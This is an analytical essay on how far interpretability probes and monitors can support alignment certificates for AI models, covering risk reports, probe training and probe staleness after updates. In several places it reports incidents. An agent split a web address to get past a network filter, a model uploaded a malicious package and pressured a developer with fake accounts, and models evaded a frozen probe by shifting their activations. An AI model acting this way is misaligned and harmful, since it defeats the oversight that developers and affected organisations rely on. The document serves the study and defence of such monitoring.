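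Claim 5 relies partly on Anthropic's argument that a model would probably have to attempt something harmful many times, so monitoring would catch at least one attempt. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of catching each attempt, it has about a 96% chance of catching at least one of 30 attempts. If there is also a 20% chance that the monitor can't detect this kind of behaviour at all, the figure falls to 77%, and no number of further attempts can raise it above 80%. thezvi identifies a more basic problem with Claim 6. If pervasive misalignment has remained unknown, the monitoring has already failed to reveal it, so the same monitoring is unlikely to prevent the harm.

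For Claim 7, Anthropic lists eight pathways to catastrophe, including sabotage of safety research, backdoors in code and a model copying itself to outside computers. thezvi compares such a list to test data. If the developer prepared its answers with those eight threats in mind, they are weak evidence that it has an answer to a ninth.

### What the internal evidence is for

In Claim 1, covert capability means the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight that Anthropic relies on. The evidence is that the models do badly at reasoning without writing it down, leaving things out of their written reasoning, disguising their actions and misbehaving selectively. This evidence all comes from tests, and a model that recognised the tests could do badly on purpose. thezvi is somewhat reassured by readings from natural language autoencoders, which describe activations in words, because strategic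 underperformance might have shown up in those descriptions.

In the earlier reports, Anthropic also used internal evidence to defend the behavioural evidence against the suspicion that the model had faked it. The *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, places exploratory interpretability under the claim that the model could not undermine its alignment assessment. In April, the white-box evidence on Mythos Preview included the experiment that suppressed the model's test awareness. Anthropic then rated the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models", and judged that the model's ability to deceive was not strong enough to invalidate the other evidence.

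An invented example shows how much this could help. Suppose ten of every 100 models are pervasively misaligned, and two of those ten have strong covert capabilities. An audit catches 90% of the eight ordinary misaligned models but only 10% of the two covert ones, and never flags an aligned model. On average it misses 0.8 ordinary misaligned models and 1.8 covert ones, so a model that passes has a 1 in 36 chance of being misaligned. Covert models account for 69% of that chance, and more behavioural tests of the same kind would barely reduce the risk from them. A white-box method that raised detection of covert models from 10% to 50% would lower the overall chance to 1 in 51. If Claim 1 were certainly true, the audit would catch 90% of all ten misaligned models, and the chance would be 1 in 91.

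Anthropic also used internal evidence to interpret an incident it already knew about. 凤凰网's *Anthropic：旗下智能体会攻击同类并隐藏自身违规痕迹* (2026), a Chinese news story on the August report, describes a Mythos 5 agent whose task was to extract data from a public web page, although its rules banned internet access. After the system blocked its first request, the agent split the web address into pieces, which got a second request past the filter. In its reasoning, the agent described this second request as a harmless connectivity test. Anthropic said the autoencoder confirmed that the agent was deliberately looking for a way around the restriction.

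That is close to the question of whether M "knowingly" misreports. But splitting the address was good evidence of intent, so the autoencoder mostly corroborated what the agent's actions already suggested. It would have added more if the actions had been ambiguous, but then nobody could have checked its explanation.

### Why the rating rose

The August report raised its rating of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic thought its claims could still support "very low" but chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Axios reports that Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents. thezvi agrees with the higher rating and adds that it already follows from Claim 8. If the risk from engineered misalignment is "low", a total that includes that risk can't be "very low".

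Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases where Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Evaluators had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected the models to the real internet. Three are the hacking incidents mentioned earlier, which Anthropic found by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed some transcripts, and the fourth incident, from January, was discovered only in August. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as severe.

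In the most worrying incident, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. It repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't, and Anthropic considers its actions consistent with knowing that the situation was real. Anthropic then edited the transcript to make this clearer. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm and still took offensive actions. This behavioural experiment tested whether the model's stated belief explained its conduct, which a reading of the original activations could not have done.

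Anthropic's audits before release found the kind of misalignment behind the incidents but underestimated its severity. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) attributes the incidents partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and says earlier system cards had described both. This is rare evidence about misalignment that nobody planted. A certificate that reported only whether a fault was present would have left out its severity, which was the most important part.

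Internal evidence might help settle a dispute that arose from a separate incident. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 to be the most aggressive model tested, but disagree about why newer models behaved better. Their training may have improved, or they may have recognised that they were being tested. The outputs are the same either way, so the two sides would need to measure test awareness inside the newer models, suppress it, and see whether the bad behaviour returned.

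### A goal for interpretability, set and retired

In February 2026, Anthropic publicly set a goal for its alignment assessments, to be met by October 1. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it aimed to use interpretability in a way that "produces meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". It also promised to test its alignment arguments thoroughly, probably by auditing deliberately misaligned models. It had high confidence in achieving the parts of the goal that didn't involve interpretability and moderate confidence in the rest, partly because interpretability work on a new model might not be finished by release.

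Anthropic retired the goal on October 19. It said interpretability had become an important part of its assessments, and that all recent system cards included evidence from it. The company had tested its arguments on model organisms, though less extensively than it had intended. It had also checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, but stopped doing so routinely because it found nothing that existing reviews had missed. It said it was retiring the goal while it considered which goals would do most for alignment.

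The use of interpretability in every system card doesn't establish that it added information. Anthropic dropped the check of its training data because that check found nothing new, and interpretability should also be judged by whether it finds anything new. Auditors could test this by investigating the same models with planted behaviors, with and without white-box tools, as in AuditBench. AuditBench's mixed results suggest that interpretability sometimes adds information, but no one has measured how much it adds to a particular release decision.

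Under the original goal, Anthropic also committed to an audit before publicly releasing any significantly more capable model. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) no longer contains a dated goal for alignment audits. The roadmap still lists these audits among the measures Anthropic expects to have in place by the time its systems can automate the work of large research teams, which Anthropic thinks could happen as soon as early 2027.

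### How much assurance to expect

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had set a more ambitious target in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped that developers would eventually be able to give a model something like a brain scan, with a high chance of revealing tendencies to lie or seek power, then treat the model and scan it again. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to detect most model problems reliably by 2027. Such a scan would provide much of what an alignment certificate needs, because a clean result would be strong evidence that the model had no serious fault.

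The following month, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, in effect replied with a post titled *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He argued that interpretability tools make errors and leave parts of a model unexplained, so failing to find deception can't establish that there is none. He was no more confident in behavioural methods. He recommended using interpretability as one of several layers of defence, each of which might catch what the others miss.

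Amodei and Nanda disagree mainly about how reliable a clean result could become, and the evidence so far, such as the sandbagging game, favours Nanda. But Amodei's target was for 2027, so earlier failures don't show that it was unreachable. FAR.AI argues more narrowly for white-box tools as a way to detect lies that a model won't admit to under questioning. A lie detector can be useful even if it misses some lies, provided the miss rate has been measured, whereas the brain scan has to find problems that nobody has specified.

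By the end of that year, Nanda's team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith, Nanda and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's new approach, which is to pick problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well and to judge progress by experimental results. For a certifier, this approach favours a simple probe that demonstrably improves detection over an elegant explanation that doesn't.

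Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 3, 2026). The team's main focus had been a long-term attempt to fully understand how models work. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including monitors for misalignment that doesn't show up in a model's words and investigations into the causes of bad behaviour. The team has spent considerable effort on the cybersecurity incidents, where the question is often what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

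One of Lindsey's reasons directly affects the August argument. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Part of the August evidence for Claim 1 was that the models it covered were weak at unwritten reasoning. thezvi notes that Anthropic admits many of the other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. Anthropic therefore can't simply reuse the August argument for Mythos 5.2, and will have to rely more on the internal evidence that played a supporting part in August.

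Google DeepMind also uses activations, but it uses the probes described earlier to detect misuse by Gemini's users after release. OpenAI's comparison of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol concerns written reasoning, which is black-box evidence. These examples don't show whether either company also uses activations when deciding whether to release a model.

### What outside reviewers have been able to check

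Anthropic's risk reports are declarations rather than certificates under the ISO/IEC definitions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, has reviewed several of them. METR (2026) received an unredacted copy of the Opus 4.6 report, along with other material. METR's access to the August report varied by section.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives METR's assessment of the argument above. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could look for gaps in the reasoning but couldn't rerun a probe or compare an autoencoder's explanations with the transcripts behind them. According to a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by the blogger this report calls thezvi, METR questioned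 the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a different section, on the risk that AI will speed up AI research. Internal evidence matters least in that section, but METR had much more access for this review, including to a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use on July 15 was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

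A reviewer can also reject an argument without showing that its conclusion is false. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the equivalent part of the February report, found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had judged the model's capability mainly from an internal survey of 16 staff, because the model had already reached the top of most of the tests. A certificate states that particular evidence supports a particular claim, so a failure of this kind is enough reason to withhold it.

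Preparing for outside review can also improve a developer's own evidence. Anthropic discovered the fourth cybersecurity incident while assembling transcripts to share with METR.

### What a certifier would need

Checking M's certificate would require more access than METR had for the misalignment section. Each kind of access in the table allows different checks.

| Access | What a certifier could check |
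| --- | --- |
| The developer's full report | Whether the conclusions follow from the stated evidence |
| Transcripts, labels and probe scores | Whether the labels are right and the error rates correctly calculated |
| The ability to run M and record its activations | Whether the probe works on the certifier's own cases |
| The ability to fine-tune copies of M | Whether the audit catches misaligned models that the certifier has planted |
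| Logs from real use | Whether M's tasks resemble the ones in the tests |

The certifier could submit its test cases and code to the developer's computers and receive the scores without taking the weights away, much as Seth and Sankarapu propose with their secure environment. But then it has to know that the developer ran the code on M and that customers are using the same M. Anthropic has built a prototype that could help. According to the company, it runs on Anthropic's production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. Anthropic built it to detect attackers who tamper with a model, but a certifier would need a version whose results it could verify without relying on the developer.

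Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators, who would get deeper access to models and internal information than outside reviewers usually have. It also plans to publish a policy proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support such access. Anthropic says the proposal will cover who funds the evaluators, what access they need and how to protect their independence. An evaluator who works inside the company can learn which tests the developer ran and abandoned, which a written report is unlikely to reveal in full. But the evaluator may also come to depend on the company for access, income or future work. M's buyers would have more reason to trust an evaluator the developer could not choose or dismiss.

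Someone also has to request the review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects much of the company's board, can request an external review of the risk report. thezvi notes that it had not done so for the August report.

The right to publish matters as much as access. For the October review, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues made minor changes in response to its comments but say they changed none of their conclusions. The November terms were better because, although Anthropic could redact non-public information, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. A certifier needs terms at least this strong. If a developer can block bad verdicts, the public may see only good ones, and a missing certificate could mean either that M failed its review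 or that nobody reviewed it.

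## Training a model against its monitor

A certifier with full access to M could still be misled if the developer had used the probe to train M. A developer can reduce the number of misreports the probe flags by penalising M for each flag during training. M might then report its work more honestly, or it might go on misreporting in a way the probe doesn't flag. The probe's scores fall in both cases, so low scores can no longer support a certificate.

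This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The law applies to behavioural tests too. Anthropic found that leading models would blackmail engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, training on similar scenarios suppressed the blackmail but didn't reduce misalignment in audits that weren't used in the training.

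thezvi calls training on interpretability tools "the most forbidden technique", in a passage that *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) quotes, because developers need those tools to find out when a model is misbehaving. (CoT is short for chain of thought, a model's written reasoning.) Nanda (2026), in *It is reasonable to research how to use model internals in training*, replies that all alignment training relies on some imperfect stand-in for good behaviour. He sees no fundamental reason to exclude internals, which might show, for example, whether a model behaved well only because it knew it was being watched. He thinks experiments should settle how much damage such training does to the tools.

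### Penalising failures or discarding models

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one* (MacDermott, 2025) compares two uses of the same test. In its example, ten of every 100 models are aligned, 90% of aligned models pass, and 90% of misaligned ones fail. If the developer discards every model that fails, nine aligned and nine misaligned models remain, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned.

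The developer could instead penalise failure during training. If the test is easy to get around, a small change to the weights lets any misaligned model pass, so all 100 models pass and the chance is back to 10%. MacDermott concedes that this 10% rests on a guess about how training would go, whereas the 50% follows from the assumptions.

Discarding models that fail the test also has limits. Only 18 in 100 pass, so the developer needs five or six attempts on average. A comment on the post points out that the attempts may not be independent, since one flaw could spoil all of a developer's methods. Repeating the test for the certificate also adds no evidence, because every surviving model has already passed it. A second test with the same error rates would raise the chance that a surviving model is aligned from 50% to 90% if its errors were independent of the first test's, but would leave it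 at 50% if the errors were the same.

### A loss that includes a probe

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich and in Tübingen, measures what happens to a probe under this pressure. The researchers started with two models that comply with harmful requests: Mistral 7B, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B altered to stop it refusing. They tried to make the models safer using only probe scores as the alignment signal.

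The probe learned from 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers in an existing dataset. At each training step, the model wrote answers to eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, and the probe gave every token a raw score z, with positive scores meaning "harmful". Training adjusted a small set of added weights to reduce

average of max(0, 1 + z) + β × KL.

A token that scores 2 adds a penalty of 3, and one that scores −0.5 adds 0.5. Tokens at −1 or below add nothing, so lowering their scores further doesn't reduce the penalty. The KL term, weighted by β, measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary, harmless exchanges have moved from the original model's. It discourages the model from lowering its probe scores by losing its general abilities. The formula doesn't directly measure whether an answer is harmful.

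The researchers compared three ways of handling the probe. A frozen probe stays the same throughout. A continuously updated probe is trained further after every step, using the changed model's activations on the same labelled answers. A retrained probe is replaced after every step with a new one fitted from scratch.

The table gives their results for a single linear probe. Harmfulness is an AI judge's average score, from 0 to 1, for answers to 40 harmful requests. The last two columns show how well a new probe, fitted after training ended, separated harmful from harmless answers in the dataset.

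| Probe during training | Harmfulness, Mistral | Harmfulness, Llama | Fresh probe's AUROC, Mistral | Fresh probe's AUROC, Llama |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Retrained | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.88 | 0.90 |

### How the models got past a frozen probe

Models trained against a frozen probe reduced the penalty to zero but kept giving harmful answers. The probe's scores for harmful and harmless answers both fell, until the harmful answers were on the safe side of its fixed boundary.

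For example, two harmful answers might score 3 and 2 and two harmless ones −2 and −3. If training lowers every score by 4, the harmful answers score −1 and −2 and the harmless ones −6 and −7. With the threshold at 0, recall falls from 100% to zero, but the AUROC is still 1.0 because every harmful answer still outscores every harmless one. A certificate that gave only the AUROC would not show this failure. Lowering the threshold to −4 would repair this probe, but only someone with labelled cases would know to do it.

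A uniform shift evades the probe only until the next update, which moves the boundary back between the two groups. This is probably why updating the probe pushed the models towards changing their answers.

The updated and retrained probes also rotated, by up to about 90 degrees from the original. For example, a probe with weights (1, 0, 2) is at 90 degrees to the earlier toy probe, which had weights (2, 0, −1), because 2×1 + 0×0 − 1×2 = 0.

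Probes for the same property can differ a lot even when the model hasn't changed. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, trained ten probes for one model on different samples of the same data. The average similarity between the probes' weights corresponds to an angle of about 76 degrees. The Zurich and Tübingen researchers reused the same labelled answers for every update, so different samples can't explain the rotation they found. Still, the angle between probes is a poor measure of how far the model's own representation of harm has moved.

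### What a fresh probe can still read

Nanda had expected training against a regularly retrained probe to do more damage than training against a frozen one, because it pressures the model to become hard to probe at all. In this experiment, fresh probes worked about equally well after all three regimes. But some later layers became harder to probe in the retrained regime, and training lasted at most 50 steps, so he could still be right about longer training.

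The researchers conclude that training against updated probes need not prevent later audits. This is encouraging, but the AUROC doesn't show whether a model has become safer, because it is almost the same for the frozen regime, where the models remained harmful, as for the other two.

The main test also used answers from the dataset, not ones the trained model had written. It shows that the model still distinguishes harmful text from harmless text, as a model that understands the text probably would. M's certificate requires a probe that detects M's own misreports, which this test did not check.

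In one of the paper's examples, a trained Llama model was asked for a tutorial on making a bomb. It reinterpreted "bomb" as a kind of dish and gave a harmless recipe, but a fresh probe still gave its highest scores to the word "bomb". The researchers take this as a sign that the harmful concept remains detectable, but for a certifier it is closer to a false alarm, since the model's response was harmless.

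### What happened to the answers

The models kept at least 95% of their general ability at the training steps the researchers selected, and refused at most 6% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. But they rarely refused harmful requests outright. Some answers changed the subject or offered a program with the working parts missing, and many, especially from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text. The tests of general ability used ordinary questions, so they wouldn't have revealed these responses to harmful requests.

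The honesty experiment went better in this respect. The researchers trained Qwen3-14B against continuously updated probes for deception and tested it on 100 prompts from the MASK benchmark. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with a single linear probe and to 75% with a set of them, and the answers stayed coherent. The gains are probably a little overstated, because the researchers chose the best training step using the same 100 prompts. After training, a fresh probe had an AUROC of 0.98 on the kind of instructed lies used in training but only 0.72 on MASK. A probe on the original model had an AUROC of 0.73 on MASK, so training had barely changed this.

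The improvement in harmlessness was also fragile. The researchers fine-tuned a Llama model that had been trained against 16 non-linear probes on 400 harmless conversations, and its harmfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.83. The standard Llama model, which had only ordinary safety training, stayed at about 0.12 after the same fine-tuning. A certificate for the probe-trained model would have needed to lapse at the first fine-tuning, even on harmless data.

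### Fine-tuning and preference training

The training method matters as well as the treatment of the probe. Wehner and Fritz tried to make Gemma-3-1B, a model with about one billion parameters and no alignment training, give fewer toxic replies to toxic comments.

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate toxic comments, and the loss included a penalty equal to a frozen probe's estimate of the probability of toxicity. The training software could therefore calculate which changes to the activations would lower the probe's score. In preference optimisation, the model wrote five replies to each prompt, and training made the reply the probe scored as least toxic more likely relative to the one it scored as most toxic. Here the probe's scores only determined which replies were used, so the software could not directly calculate which changes to the activations would lower them.

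| Training | Toxic replies | Original probe | Unused probes | Retrained probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferences chosen by a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preferences chosen by a probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Fine-tuning without a penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning with a probe penalty | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |

The last three columns are AUROCs. About 22% of replies were toxic before any training. After fine-tuning with the penalty, the original probe scored 0.942, but retrained probes scored 0.973. Wehner and Fritz therefore see little need to train against a large set of probes if the probes can be retrained afterwards.

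In preference optimisation, probes worked better after the model was trained with a probe than after it was trained with a text classifier. Wehner and Fritz suggest that training favoured keeping the features that separated preferred replies from rejected ones. This explanation needs more evidence, because they ran each experiment once and describe the results as noisy. With only 100 test prompts, the difference between 38% and 35% could easily be due to chance. Oddly, the retrained probes did worse than the unused ones after classifier training, perhaps because too few toxic replies were left to learn from.

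### Whether the trait is gone

Neither study can show whether training removed the trait or only its output. Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that their model may have stopped reasoning in toxic ways, or may have kept doing so while writing inoffensive replies. A new probe doesn't settle the question, because M might represent a report as false either to avoid writing it, if M is honest, or to make it convincing, if M is dishonest.

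Harmful answers returned after training on 400 harmless conversations, which suggests that the first training had suppressed the behaviour without removing much of what produced it. The researchers suggest that the later training may have overridden the small update from the first, but they haven't tested this.

Both teams could check whether behaviour had improved because harmful and toxic answers are visible in the text. No such check is possible for a misreport that leaves no trace in the log. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* also cites earlier work showing that models can be trained to escape monitors that read their activations.

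### Keeping a monitor in reserve

M's developer should therefore keep at least one monitor out of training and use it only for certification. A new probe trained on the same 300 misreports isn't independent enough. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues more generally that what matters is how far the evaluation tools' failures overlap with the training tools'. The reserved monitor should have its own labelled cases and preferably use a different method. The certifier could hold the monitor and its cases so that the developer couldn't train on them even by accident.

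A reserve monitor loses some of its value each time the developer acts on its results. If M fails and the developer changes M until it passes, the monitor has helped select the version that passed. To limit this, Anthropic says it keeps its monitoring and audits out of training as a "test set". When they reveal a problem, staff build a small fixed test that reproduces it and use that test to compare possible fixes. The training data for the fix comes from a third source. Anthropic acknowledges that its monitors still influence training indirectly, since they determine which problems its staff work on.

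The developer also needs to record every use of a monitor, intended or not, including using it to penalize the model, filter training data, choose between versions or decide when to stop training. Anthropic said in April that it did not train Mythos Preview against monitors of activations or written reasoning, with two exceptions. Filters with access to the written reasoning had selected some of the fine-tuning data, and a technical error had let the code that scores the model's work see that reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

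The same error had affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) argues that inspecting 100 random examples of what the scoring code received would probably have caught it. Since the error affected 8% of episodes, a sample of that size would almost certainly include one. But an earlier error had affected fewer than one in 10,000 episodes, and 100 examples would catch that at most 1% of the time. The post also suggests an automated check that changes only the written reasoning and tests whether the reward changes. M's developer could run the same check by changing only the probe's scores.

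Finally, someone should fit a fresh probe after training and compare it with the old one, at a fixed threshold, on M's own labelled reports. If only the fresh probe catches the misreports, it should replace the old one. If neither probe catches them, the certificate can't rely on this kind of probe. The comparison is also useful after ordinary updates, which can make a monitor outdated without any training against it. If the training has worked, M will produce few misreports to test with. The developer may then have to train a copy of M to misreport, and a probe that catches the copy's misreports might still miss M's.

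## Retesting and repairing monitors after a model update

Developers make most updates for reasons unrelated to the monitor. The developer of M might compress it to make it cheaper to run, or train it on more examples of one customer's code. If the developer leaves the probe unchanged, it becomes a frozen monitor, which reads a model it wasn't trained on. Staleness is the accuracy a frozen monitor loses because the model has changed.

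### How often monitors go stale

How much accuracy a monitor loses depends heavily on the kind of update. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then updated the models in twelve ways and tested the old probes on the updated models. Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory. The other seven used LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains an adapter and leaves the original weights unchanged.

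For each model, Duan trained one adapter to follow general instructions, one to handle unsafe requests, and one to remove personal information from text. Duan tested each adapter both as an add-on and merged into the model's weights, which gave six updates. The seventh update used QLoRA to train a safety adapter on a model that was already quantized.

The four probes were trained to detect harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe requests among harmless ones that sound similar. Duan calls the last of these a refusal monitor, but its XSTest labels describe the request, not whether the model refused it. Each probe read the last token of the prompt at one of six layers, and Duan trained five versions on different samples of the data. Three kinds of quantization were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 combinations, or cells. Duan counts a fall in AUC of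 0.05 or more as a large drop, and a probe whose AUC falls below 0.70 as unusable.

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Large drops | Unusable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quantization (five kinds) | 840 | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA, as an add-on | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA, merged | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning doesn't depend on the 0.05 cutoff. With any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, large drops occur in fewer than 7% of quantization cells but more than 35% of cells for every kind of fine-tuning. Merging the adapter made almost no difference, and monitors failed on nearly the same cells with and without merging, so they go stale because of the new weights rather than how the developer serves them.

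The 1,680 fine-tuning cells come from only eight adapters, four for each model, so they are weaker evidence than 1,680 independent results would be. The QLoRA row covers only safety training, while the LoRA rows average over three kinds of training, which may explain why QLoRA looks worst.

The results also vary by monitor. The figures below combine all twelve updates.

| Monitor | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Median change in recall at 1% false positives | Large drops | Unusable |
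| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | −7 points | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmful requests | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10 points | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −12 points | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3 points | 7.9% | 0% |

Quantization caused only 16 large drops across all four monitors, so the privacy monitor must have had a large drop in at least 82% of its fine-tuning cells. Duan suggests two reasons for this. Whether a text contains an actual phone number or address is a fine detail, which a model may represent in directions that are easy to disturb. Some of the fine-tuning also directly retrained how the models handle personal information.

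Tracking only AUC can miss a large drop in recall. The high-stakes monitor's median AUC fell by just 0.014, but its median recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 12 percentage points. A similar drop would take M's probe from 85% recall to 73%, below the 80% on its certificate. The monitor's recall figures are rough because each test set had at most about 150 negative cases, so a 1% false-positive rate allows at most one or two false positives.

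### Why the signal survives

New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. If a frozen probe had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, a new one would typically reach about 0.898. The updated model therefore still contains the information, but the old probe's weights no longer match the direction that encodes it, which Duan calls representational drift.

Quantization causes little drift, probably because it is designed to keep the model's outputs the same, which seems to preserve most of the internal arrangement too. Fine-tuning isn't designed to do this, so it can move the activations in any way that helps with the new task, and nothing in the training penalises changes that make an outside probe useless.

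Duan checked recovery in only 42 cells, and all four monitors detect properties of the prompt. After an update, a model is likely to keep representing whether a request is harmful, because that affects how it should answer. A sign of deception that is only a by-product of deceiving might be less likely to persist.

### Realignment without labels

If the information has only moved, it may be possible to move it back. The developer runs the old and updated models on the same ordinary texts, which need no labels, and records both activations for each text. The developer then looks for a matrix A that turns the updated activations into the old ones. One way to do this is to minimise the sum over all the texts of

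‖Aφ′(x) − φ(x)‖²,

where φ(x) is the old model's activation on text x and φ′(x) is the updated model's. The frozen probe h then scores h(Aφ′(x)) instead of h(φ′(x)).

The toy update from earlier, which swapped the first and third entries of every activation, shows how this works. Suppose three texts had the activations (5, 1, 2), (0, 3, 1) and (2, 2, 6) before the update and (2, 1, 5), (1, 3, 0) and (6, 2, 2) after it. The only matrix that maps all three new activations to the old ones swaps the entries back, and finding it doesn't require knowing whether any of the texts was honest. The matrix returns the lie's activation from (1, 4, 3) to (3, 4, 1), and the old probe, with weights (2, 0, −1), again gives it a score of 5.

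Realigning the activations is equivalent to changing the probe. Applying A and then the old weights gives the same score as applying the weights (−1, 0, 2) directly to the updated activations. These are the weights of the new probe that solved this problem earlier. Realignment is one way to find the counterpart probe in Lee and Kondor's theorem.

Real updates are more complicated. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model has activations with 3,584 entries, so a full matrix contains nearly 13 million numbers. Fitting it well may take many texts, but unlabelled text is easy to get. The developer also needs to keep a working copy of the old model.

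Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, fitting the matrices on separate texts. The privacy monitor's AUC was about 0.855 before the updates. The three updates lowered it to roughly 0.71 or 0.72, and realignment restored it to between 0.853 and 0.861. These are Duan's best label-free results, but choosing between several matrices would require some labelled cases.

Of the 216 cells, 105 were not stale enough to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. The standard was lenient, since a repair only had to recover half the lost AUC or bring it back above 0.70. For example, a monitor that fell from 0.95 to 0.75 would count as repaired at 0.85. Typical results were much better, and the harmfulness monitor ended slightly above its original 0.951. As a control, Duan tried random matrices and matrices fitted to mismatched pairs of texts. Both made the probes much worse, so the improvement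 depends on matching each text with itself.

These results are AUCs, so they don't show whether recall at a 1% false-positive rate also recovered. M's probe also differs from Duan's monitors in two ways that could make repair harder. First, it reads reports that M writes, and in a small check of 12 cells, Duan found that AUC fell more for probes that read the response (0.082) than for probes that read the prompt (0.030).

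Second, the honesty of a report can depend on the model, unlike the presence of personal information in a prompt. Suppose fine-tuning teaches M to hide failures on database tasks that it used to report. Realignment would be fitted to map M's new activations on those tasks back to the old honest ones. If database tasks made up much of the paired text, the matrix could erase the signal the probe relies on. The developer can avoid this by fitting the matrix on text unrelated to reporting results, but must then test whether it also works on M's reports.

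### Predicting which monitors to check first

A developer with dozens of monitors may not be able to retest all of them at once. Duan trained predictors to estimate how much accuracy each probe would lose, using only information available before anyone tests the updated model. The inputs included the type of update, the layer, the probe's original accuracy, and how far apart the two classes were in the old activations.

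Duan tested the predictors by leaving out one type of update at a time and checking how well they ranked its cells. Scores are rank correlations, which are 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The best predictor scored 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple table of past averages. When Duan left out one of the two models instead, the scores were 0.67 and 0.64, a smaller improvement than the 0.05 Duan had set as the standard for success. A developer with a new model might do almost as well with a table of which monitors and updates have caused trouble before.

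Duan recommends using the predictions to decide which cells to retest first. When only 30% of the cells could be retested, starting with those at highest predicted risk caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops than the alternatives did. But cells with a low predicted risk still need testing. M's certificate depends on one probe, so its developer has nothing to rank and should retest that probe.

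### Probes that read angles to reference texts

Another option is to build the probe so that it needs less repair. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, choose a few hundred reference texts, which they call anchors. They describe each new activation u by its angle to the activation v of each anchor:

angle = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖)).

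With 300 anchors, every activation becomes a list of 300 angles, however many entries it had. An anchored probe is a probe trained on these lists. The preferred version joins the activations from several layers into one long vector before measuring the angles, so nobody has to choose a layer.

In the toy model, suppose one anchor has the activation (1, 0, 0). The lie at (3, 4, 1) is 54° from it, and the honest statement at (1, 4, 3) is 79° from it. After the update swaps the first and third entries, the anchor moves to (0, 0, 1) and the lie to (1, 4, 3), but the angle between them is still 54°. A probe that uses only angles would give the lie the same score as before.

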